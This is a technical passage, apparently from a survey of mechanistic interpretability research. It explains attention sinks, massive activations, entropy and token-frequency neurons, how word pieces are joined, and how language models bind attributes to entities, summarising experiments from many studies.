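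*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations lead to attention sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always one and the early attention layers transform it in the same way whatever text follows. This moves its vector towards a direction to which one early MLP block responds very strongly. In seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The vectors for full stops and line breaks can move towards the same direction because early heads at those positions attend mostly to the token itself.

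The MLP block multiplies two projections of its input together, so its output grows with the square of the match:

output in channel k ≈ λ(k) × (match between the input and the direction)²

The factor λ(k) is very large for a few channels and small for the rest. These few channels respond to nearly the same direction, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. Most tokens barely match that direction and are unaffected.

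Later blocks add relatively little to these channels, so the huge values stay in the residual stream until a block near the end writes equally large values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, they last from layer 2 to layer 31 of 32.

Normalisation turns vectors dominated by the same huge values into nearly the same vector. Suppose two tokens have the four-entry vectors (1,000, −500, 2, −1) and (1,000, −500, −2, 1), where only the last two entries carry information about the token. Dividing each vector by the root mean square of its entries, about 559, turns both into roughly (1.79, −0.89, 0.00, 0.00), which almost erases the difference between them.

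A head that computes its key from this vector gets nearly the same key on every input. A sink forms only in some heads, where the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. Those heads attend to the sink by default.

### Removing the activations from trained models

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became too large to represent, and average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of typical activations had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts also had no effect, leaving perplexity at 5.47 on one test set and accuracy at 69%. They concluded that the activations work as biases, constants that the model needs but that carry no information about the input.

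Models vary greatly in how much they depend on these constants. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models. Zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 7.3 to over 18,000 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 6.1 to 6.2 in Microsoft's Phi-4. Even within the Gemma 3 family, perplexity rose from 6.9 to 172 in the 4-billion-parameter model but stayed at 5.5 in the 12-billion-parameter one. OLMo 2 7B had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would fail.

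### Sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether sinks need massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, and changing one part of the design at a time. The table gives some of their results. The sink ratio is the share of heads that put a large part of their attention on the sink.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
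|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

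Changing the normalisation shrank the massive activations to a fraction of their usual size without harming perplexity, and the models still used the first token as a sink. Sinks therefore do not require massive activations, since these models formed them by a different mechanism.

Other researchers treat sinks as a consequence of the activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats them this way because strong sinks appear in the layer after the activations emerge. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Changing one number in the first token's vector in Llama 3.2 1B eliminated the massive activations, and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. Part of the remaining 0.46 is automatic, because the average includes the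 first token, which can attend only to itself. In a ten-token sentence, evenly spread attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29.

The two sets of results are compatible because a model that learned to build its sinks from massive activations depends on them, while a model trained without that option learns to build sinks another way. Ablating massive activations in a trained model can show that this model depends on them, but not whether transformers need them in general.

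### One layer or one channel

Shi and colleagues trace massive activations to a single layer, the seventh in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. They attribute the jump in activation size to the layer's MLP block and the normalisation just before it, which amplifies the first token more than the others.

Mao and colleagues narrowed the cause to a single channel of the MLP block's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is channel 894 of 2,048. For one token in first position, its value was 8.8, while every other channel's value was below 2 in magnitude. They then fed the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest entry to channel 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other channels. They found a corresponding channel in five more models of up to 32 billion parameters, though its position differed in each.

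Mao and colleagues also dispute a step in the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who derive the squared match by assuming that the block's activation function leaves its input almost unchanged for these tokens. Mao and colleagues tested six models and found this approximately true only of Llama 2 7B. They derive their own result without the assumption, and the output still grows with the square of the channel's value. The two accounts therefore disagree about the details of the amplifier, but both have an early block that responds to one direction in its input.

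Massive activations often arise in a single layer, but not always. Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two blocks that produce them in Qwen2.5 7B, and in some older models they build up gradually. When they trained a model with attention layers in place of all its MLP blocks, activations of up to 637 still accumulated over many layers. A strong MLP block speeds up this process but isn't necessary.

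### Why training produces such large values

The size of the activations is puzzling because normalisation removes a vector's overall size before the next block uses it. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the explanation in training. Training uses the gradient to determine how to change each number to reduce the loss, and the gradient travels backwards through the same connections that carry information forwards. A token that many later tokens attend to therefore receives gradient from all of them. In the models they examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

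Normalisation also shrinks the gradient during backpropagation, roughly in proportion to the size of the vector, so a vector ten times larger lets through about a tenth as much gradient. On this account, massive activations protect earlier layers from the concentrated gradient that sinks create.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model in which they weakened the gradient through small value vectors, such as those of sink tokens. They left the forward calculation and the rest of the design unchanged. The massive activations shrank considerably, but most of the sinks remained. This is good evidence that gradients help cause the activations.

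In the table, the model trained only on later positions fits this account poorly. It had far fewer sinks than the standard model, yet its largest activation was ten times bigger. If the activations respond to gradients from sinks, we would expect a model with fewer sinks to have smaller activations, unless its gradient was unusually concentrated for another reason.

There is also evidence that massive activations serve other functions. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an experiment in which small models produced their answers from a separate, protected part of the residual stream. The outliers reappeared there, which the paper presents as a sign that they are useful. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that the activations grow during training as the model becomes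 more resistant to small disturbances of its token vectors. But both could increase without one causing the other. The models with modified normalisation also predicted text just as well without massive activations.

### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks not only give idle heads a default but also slow the mixing of information between tokens, because a head that attends to a sink with a small value vector mixes almost nothing. With enough attention layers and a long enough text, mixing can make the tokens' vectors too similar to be useful, and a small change to one token can disturb all the others.

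The argument predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with at least 80% of their attention on the first token rose from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the opening marker. However, removing a marker that a model has always seen can break the model in other ways, which makes this test less conclusive. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed marker, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

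The argument also implies that training on longer texts should produce stronger sinks, but the evidence conflicts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found practically no sinks with texts of 128 tokens and many more with longer ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found sink ratios of 42% to 46% whether the maximum length was 256 or 4,096 tokens. When they counted the loss only from position 1,024 onwards, the ratio fell to 13%. They concluded that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

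One team varied the maximum text length, while the other also excluded the early positions from training. Their models also differed about sixtyfold in size. Both explanations involve limiting what a token takes from the rest of the text. But the model with a 13% sink ratio had the same perplexity as the standard one, which counts against Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts.

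### Designs that remove sinks

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, giving them another way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Gated attention does this by multiplying a head's output by a factor that can be close to zero. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a gate computed from the current token's vector reduced the sink ratio from 46% to 6.4%. A fixed gate, which cannot respond to the text, reduced it only to 41.3%. This is the clearest evidence that heads use sinks to switch themselves off, because the sink ratio fell sharply only when the gate could switch heads off depending on the token.

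Gating did not measurably worsen perplexity. Removing massive activations makes models easier to run at low numerical precision, where one huge value can force all the others to be rounded to a few widely spaced values. Owen and colleagues note that activations in Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, the upper limit of a common 16-bit number format, and caused numerical errors.

Earlier designs gave heads a dedicated place to attend to. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with an extra token at the start of every text, and that token alone was enough to serve as a sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, and massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance. Owen and colleagues found that this method did not work in every model.

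Weakening sinks in a trained model is riskier. Shi and colleagues masked channels that attention receives from the first token in Qwen3-4B. Masking 10% of them raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9, but masking all of them lowered it to 37.9.

Some sinks may also do more than switch heads off. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations of sinks in the literature, as empty positions and as places where the model stores information to collect later. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both in image models. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal size, so attending to them did almost nothing. Others had similar attention patterns but normal-sized value vectors, and the head added nearly the same vector to every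 position. Gating eliminated the first kind and increased the second, so a lower sink ratio doesn't guarantee that all the sinks' functions are gone. Whether sinks in language models divide in the same way remains to be tested.

### What such a general mechanism explains

Attention sinks and massive activations explain very little about why a model answers "Rome" and not "Paris", because they are almost the same in both cases. They would still rank among the best research targets if judged by generality and the effect of ablation, since sinks operate in nearly every forward pass and zeroing four massive activations can ruin a model.

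This constancy also affects which methods can detect massive activations. If every text starts with the same marker, activation patching between two prompts changes nothing at that position, because the marker's vectors are identical in both. The MLP block that writes the massive activations can look essential to every task when researchers replace its output with zeros, but may be left out of every task circuit when they replace its output with an average.

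Knowing about sinks helps researchers read attention patterns. A large weight on the first token usually means that a head is contributing little, not that the token matters to the answer. It also helps explain why a sink head appeared in the circuits of six tasks, and why models can fail on long runs of one repeated word.

The sink does not determine when a head switches on or what it then does. For the apostrophe head in Gemma, both depend on the head's own query-key and output-value calculations, which differ from those of another head with the same sink. In Llama 3.1 405B, one explanation covers the default state of about 12,600 heads, but researchers still have to find out separately what makes each head leave that state.

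## Neurons that recur across models and regulate confidence

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in a medium-sized version of GPT-2 that makes an attention head in the next layer attend more to the opening marker, which acts as the attention sink. Removing the neuron's contribution from that head's input made the head attend less to the marker and made its output larger.

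Gurnee and colleagues' main question was whether separately trained models develop the same neurons. Olah and colleagues had speculated that similar parts form across models and tasks, and Gurnee and colleagues tested the claim about models.

### Matching neurons between models

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models with the same design and training text but different random starting values. They chose such similar models because models that differ more should have less in common. For every neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. A correlation of 1 means that two neurons always vary together.

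Among tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well without being the same neuron. The researchers therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, which keep the layer's information but not its individual neurons:

excess correlation = average over the four models of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

For example, if a neuron's best matches average 0.9 and the mixtures average 0.3, its excess correlation is 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeded 0.5, but they did not claim a principled basis for that threshold.

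Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" suggests that universal neurons may be rarer in larger models. However, Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

The universal neurons were easier to interpret than most neurons. They were usually inactive but occasionally fired strongly, as expected of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters each had a dedicated neuron. Others responded to the previous token, to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada.

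In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raised or lowered the logits of a recognisable group of tokens. One raised the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Neurons that promote such groups became more common from about the middle of the model, and suppressing neurons outnumbered them near the end. All five medium-sized GPT-2 models showed this order, as did five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

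*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, and those in the first layer had the largest effects on the output. These findings support the original result, but they come from the same family of models.

### How entropy neurons lower confidence

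Gurnee and colleagues also searched for neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. Yet one such neuron, in the last layer, had almost no direct effect on the relative scores of tokens. When they set its activation to higher values, the entropy of the prediction rose. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens, and it is zero when one token has all of it. They called such neurons entropy neurons.

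*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. GPT-2 Small converts a final vector of 768 entries into 50,257 logits. About a dozen directions in the vector's space barely affect any logit, and entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. This makes the final vector larger without directly favouring any token. The last normalisation then divides the whole vector by its standard deviation, which has grown, so the part that determines the logits shrinks.

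Suppose, with invented numbers, that an entropy neuron raises the standard deviation from 10 to 20. Ignoring any learned shift, every logit halves:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 84% | 2 | 63% |
| B | 2 | 11% | 1 | 23% |
| C | 1 | 4% | 0.5 | 14% |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the gaps between their logits halve and the entropy rises from 0.52 to 0.91. The loss rises from 0.17 to 0.46 if A is the correct token, and falls from 3.17 to 1.96 if C is correct. The neuron therefore slightly increases the loss on good predictions but greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

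Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by setting each neuron to its average activity, first letting the normalisation respond to the change and then holding its divisor fixed. The effect on the loss was about the same either way for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but fixing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and nearly all of it for some.

Researchers found entropy neurons in five model families, but the neurons did not all rely equally on normalisation. It accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, compared with 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. In Pythia and Gemma, most of the effect must come from something else, such as direct changes to the logits. One possible reason for the difference is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia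 160M, the one trained with dropout had more directions that hardly affected the logits.

A researcher who calculated only what each neuron adds directly to the logits would miss this mechanism.

### Token-frequency neurons

A model that knows nothing about the context does best to predict each token as often as it occurs in text generally. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move predictions towards or away from these overall frequencies. They called them token-frequency neurons. Such a neuron changes each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency, measured relative to the average:

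change in logit = strength × (log frequency of the token − average log frequency)

Suppose a text contains only the words "the", "river" and "otter", with frequencies of 67%, 24% and 9%. The values in brackets are then about 1, 0 and −1. If the model gives "otter" a logit of 4, "river" 2 and "the" 1, a neuron with strength 1 changes these to 3, 2 and 2. The probability of "otter" falls from 84% to 58%, while "the" rises from 4% to 21%, the same as "river". An entropy neuron would also have lowered confidence, but "the" would have remained less likely than "river".

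To find these neurons, the researchers ablated each neuron in the last layer and then restored only the part of the logits that follows token frequency. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, restoring that part removed about 60% of the ablation's effect on the loss for the strongest neurons.

Real neurons can work in the opposite direction from the one in the example. One neuron in Pythia 410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves predictions closer to the overall token frequencies because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

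### Confidence on repeated text

Induction heads make a model very confident when a passage repeats, and sometimes too confident, as in the "Mrs Potter" example. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated once, and tracked six entropy neurons. During the second copy, they capped one neuron at a time at its average activation from the first. Capping the most influential neuron reduced entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary web text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was up to 20%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence in both cases, but much less on web text.

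To test whether induction heads drive this neuron, they switched off the strongest one by making it attend only to the first token. The neuron's average activity fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activity fell only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating. The head's direct effect on the neuron is weak or even negative, so other heads and MLP blocks probably carry that signal to it.

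Ablating three token-frequency neurons in Pythia 410M during repeated text increased entropy, so they had been making the model more confident. One of the three, which suppresses common tokens, lowers confidence on ordinary text. Its effect on confidence therefore depends on the text, even though its output direction is fixed.

### Recurrence across models and use across tasks

The leverage argument depends on parts that serve many tasks within one model, and recurrence across models is weak evidence of that. A neuron for one letter of the alphabet, or one that only helps to add numbers, could appear in every model without being a building block for other tasks.

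Entropy neurons come much closer to being building blocks, since a model can be overconfident about any kind of text. But Gurnee and colleagues found them by looking for large weights, not by matching activity between models. In Llama 2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons that strongly affected confidence but rarely changed the top prediction, so understanding them helps explain how sure the model is of "Rome", but hardly why it prefers "Rome" to "Paris". Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction and left question answering and reasoning for future work.

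The small share of universal neurons makes it harder to reuse explanations across models. Gurnee and colleagues had raised the possibility of a "periodic table of neural circuits" to consult for each new model, but roughly 96–99% of neurons failed their test for universality, even under conditions that favoured a match. They took this as further evidence that neurons are "not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours". However, the test was strict. It required one neuron in each model to do the same job, so it could miss a method that two models share but divide differently among their neurons.

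### The renewed case for single neurons

Several studies from 2026 argue that neurons are good units of analysis after all. They mostly examine whether neurons are understandable within one model, not whether they recur across models.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how many neurons a task circuit needs. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness when all other neurons were set to their averages. The circuit was as compact as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse because they used the output of the MLP block, which mixes the neurons' contributions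 together. Circuits built from the neurons' own activity were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output.

Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that Lindsey and colleagues had found using features in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, although changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer. So roles can recur across models even when researchers have not matched any individual neurons. But Arora and colleagues selected the 23 neurons by hand, and acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

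In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata went further and argued that nearly all neurons are understandable. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, whose example of a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts helped persuade researchers that neurons mix unrelated things. Preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B counted a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. Roughly 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as a single job.

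On this account, many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron comes to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also found that image models with more capacity split a general car neuron into neurons for particular kinds of car. If this happens in language models too, two models could have understandable neurons that fail a matching test because one model divides a subject more finely than the other.

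Anthropic researchers studied what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the author of the fourth Gospel and text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This figure counts individual cases, so it does not show that 99% of neurons have one job. Facts were still distributed across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

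Even if neurons are understandable, an explanation can be short only if the model uses few of them at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen blocks raised the loss by only 2.9%, but the test left untouched one block that processes every token. When *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) included that block, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 8% to 18%.

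inneratom-ai then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Most of these may do little to distinguish one answer from another, as the 200-neuron agreement circuit suggests. Even so, a researcher who wanted to account for nearly everything the largest model computes on a single token would have hundreds of thousands of neurons to explain, however clear each one was.

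## Joining word pieces and binding attributes to entities

Attention sinks and entropy neurons operate on almost any text but have little to do with its content. Other general mechanisms process that content. A model has to join the pieces of a split word or name into one representation, a process researchers call detokenization. It also has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which person or object, which they call binding. To answer a question about "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key", a model needs binding, and if the tokenizer splits one of the names, the model needs detokenization first.

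### Why the last piece matters

A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones based on statistics rather than meaning. Llama 2's tokenizer divides "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that none of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model must somehow store what the whole sequence means. The model can most naturally assemble the word at its last piece, because attention only reaches earlier tokens. For example, at "Space", a model cannot yet tell whether the next word is "Needle" or "Jam".

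Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed detokenization as the first of four stages that every language model goes through. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models generally kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, but deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic. Attention heads in early layers put more of their attention on the previous five tokens than later heads did. In the second stage, the model builds features of the text without getting much closer to a prediction. In the last two, it forms a prediction and then sharpens it, with the help of the promoting and suppressing neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between the stages fuzzy.

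The damage from deleting the first layer is only weak evidence that early layers join word pieces. Lad and colleagues treat that layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. In Pythia, the first MLP block receives only the current token as input, so it cannot join word pieces. Deleting it removes something that all later layers depend on, whether or not the text contains split words.

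### Evidence for an inner lexicon

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the last piece comes to represent the whole word. They ran Llama 2 7B on 10,000 English words of two to four pieces, and on nonwords made by shuffling the same pieces while keeping typical endings at the end. They then used a simple classifier to predict, from the activity at the last piece, whether that piece completed a real word. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last piece of longer words, accuracy was only 61%, so the classifier was not just recognising pieces that often occur together.

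Kaplan and colleagues also artificially split words that have their own token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model joins the pieces, the activity at "ts" should come to resemble the vector with which the model normally starts processing "cats". By layer 15, the closest vector in the vocabulary belonged to the original word in more than 80% of cases, compared with about 40% when a typo had caused the split.

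Words without a token of their own have no such vector for comparison, so Kaplan and colleagues took the activity at the word's last piece and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. When this single vector came from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces of the original word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked. The researchers concluded that the model has an inner lexicon that contains many, but not all, of the words missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary.

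Feucht and colleagues found signs of the same process in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that use only weighted sums of a model's activity, to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes quickly became unable to identify either "Star" or "Wars" in the early layers. The same happened at the last pieces of split words in Wikipedia text, but not at "Star" or most other tokens. Some of the information must remain, since Llama 2 7B could write out the pieces from that position in Kaplan and colleagues' test. It has probably changed form, from a record of the pieces to a representation of the word.

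Feucht and colleagues turned this effect into a score for how strongly a model treats a sequence of n tokens as one unit. For each token they measured how much the probes' probability for the two tokens before it fell between layers 1 and 9, and for the last token they added the fall for the token itself:

score = (falls for tokens inside the sequence − falls for tokens outside it) / (1 + 2n)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at "Wars" the probability falls by 0.8 for "Wars", 0.7 for "Star", and 0.1 for the word before the name, and that nothing changes at "Star". The score is then (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.1)/5 = 0.28.

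The score worked poorly as a way of listing a model's inner lexicon. On 500 Wikipedia articles, it picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, and 44.9% of them were split words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of the split words in those articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names, although others were plausible units such as "gold medalists". The erasure is therefore clear on average but provides little information about any particular word.

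### How a model joins the pieces

Kaplan and colleagues describe two steps in how a model joins the pieces of a split word. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the earlier ones, much as a previous-token head does, and then largely stops. Then MLP blocks write vectors that resemble the whole word. When they removed only those vectors, the share of split words that the model recovered fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random MLP outputs made little difference.

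That test is partly circular, because they chose what to remove by its resemblance to the word and then measured whether the word still appeared. In a second test that avoids this problem, they split the names of countries and asked the model for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered accuracy to 74%, and removing the ones that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

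Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps using pairs of split words that share a piece. Llama 2 7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or" but "error" badly from "err" and "or". They measured success by how closely activity at the last piece, near the end of the model, matched that for the unsplit word. Then they patched activity from the successful word into the failed one. Because the words differ only in the first piece, attention has to bring whatever distinguishes them to the last piece. Patching the output of attention in the model's second layer moved the result 53% of the way to "poor".

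Other pairs share the first piece, such as "folder" ("fo" and "lder") and "food" ("fo" and "od"). For these pairs, patching attention closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP block in the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier piece, and the MLP block combines it with the last one. Much of the attention effect came from three heads. The same attention patch had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which suggests this step is fairly specific to joining pieces.

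Busigin and Pinter dispute Kaplan and colleagues' suggestion that the MLP block looks words up in a store. When Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the block's output down to zero, the match with the unsplit word fell smoothly from 0.95 to 0.78. This does not settle the disagreement, because the effect of a vector retrieved from a store would also shrink gradually if the vector were scaled down. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, since Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, which combines several vectors and can hold a word in more than one layer.

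The two steps occurred in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, from eight families. They took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Longer words also took more layers. In Llama 2 7B, two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6, with the middle pieces passing information along.

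This method needs an unsplit version of each word for comparison, so it cannot test words that the tokenizer always splits, including the rare words and names for which detokenization matters most. The evidence for such words comes from the repetition and erasure experiments, which cover only models with about 6 to 8 billion parameters.

Knowing where a model joins word pieces has already had a practical use. Kaplan and colleagues turned the joined representations of words that Llama 2 7B could recognise into new tokens, training only an adjustment to the new tokens' vectors. Texts then needed 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens. On English Wikipedia, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before. The same procedure worked on biomedical abstracts and Arabic, which is consistent with the mechanism being useful on any text.

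### Binding IDs

A model cannot answer "What does Bob have?" from its weights, because the pairing of Bob with the key exists only in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model attaches matching labels, or binding IDs, to the members of each pair. "Ann" and "cup" get one label, and "Bob" and "key" get another. To answer the question, the model looks for the object whose label matches Bob's. They proposed that the label is a vector that the model adds to its representation of the item:

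activity at an item = vector for the item + vector for its binding ID

To test this, they gave LLaMA 30B short contexts, such as one that placed Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital without naming either city, and asked which city each person lived in. They averaged the difference in activity between the second country and the first over 500 samples. The countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the first country's activity and subtracting it from the second's should swap the labels without changing the countries. They did the same for the people.

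| Intervention | Correct for the first person | Correct for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

After one swap, the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its recovery after both swaps is the most convincing result, because if the first swap had merely damaged the model, the second would have damaged it further.

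Labels from one task also worked in another. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels from contexts with three people and replaced them with labels from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own labels, 80% with labels from a task about favourite foods and 71% with labels from one about coloured shapes, compared with 33% by chance. This is direct evidence of a building block, because the labels are interchangeable across unrelated subjects. The swaps worked better in larger Pythia and LLaMA models, and a version of the task with an extra reasoning step gave similar results in a 65-billion-parameter model.

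### Lookbacks

Feng and Steinhardt showed that labels exist but not how the model uses them to reach an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps in stories with two characters and two objects. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

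According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second among its kind. The model copies the IDs of "Carla" and "cup" to two places. One copy, the address, goes to "coffee", where the drink's own ordering ID is also available. The other copy, the pointer, reaches the end of the prompt through the question. Attention matches the pointer with the address and retrieves the drink's ordering ID, "second drink", but not yet the word itself. They call this a lookback. A second lookback uses that ID to fetch the word "coffee", much as name-mover heads fetch a name in the name-completion circuit. An induction head also matches a stored record, but the model copies that record only to the following token, not to both ends of the match.

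Prakash and colleagues tested the theory with a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. They patched the activity at the end of this prompt into the run on the original story. If the activity already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the model should output "beer", which is the wrong answer in both stories. In Llama 3 70B, patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore appears to determine which drink to name before it retrieves the name.

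Prakash and colleagues found another lookback when the story mentions that one character can see the other, but could not determine exactly what information it retrieves. They also report lookbacks in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B. The same procedure recurs with different contents, which fits Olah and colleagues' idea of motifs. But each test used 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results do not show what happens when tracking fails.

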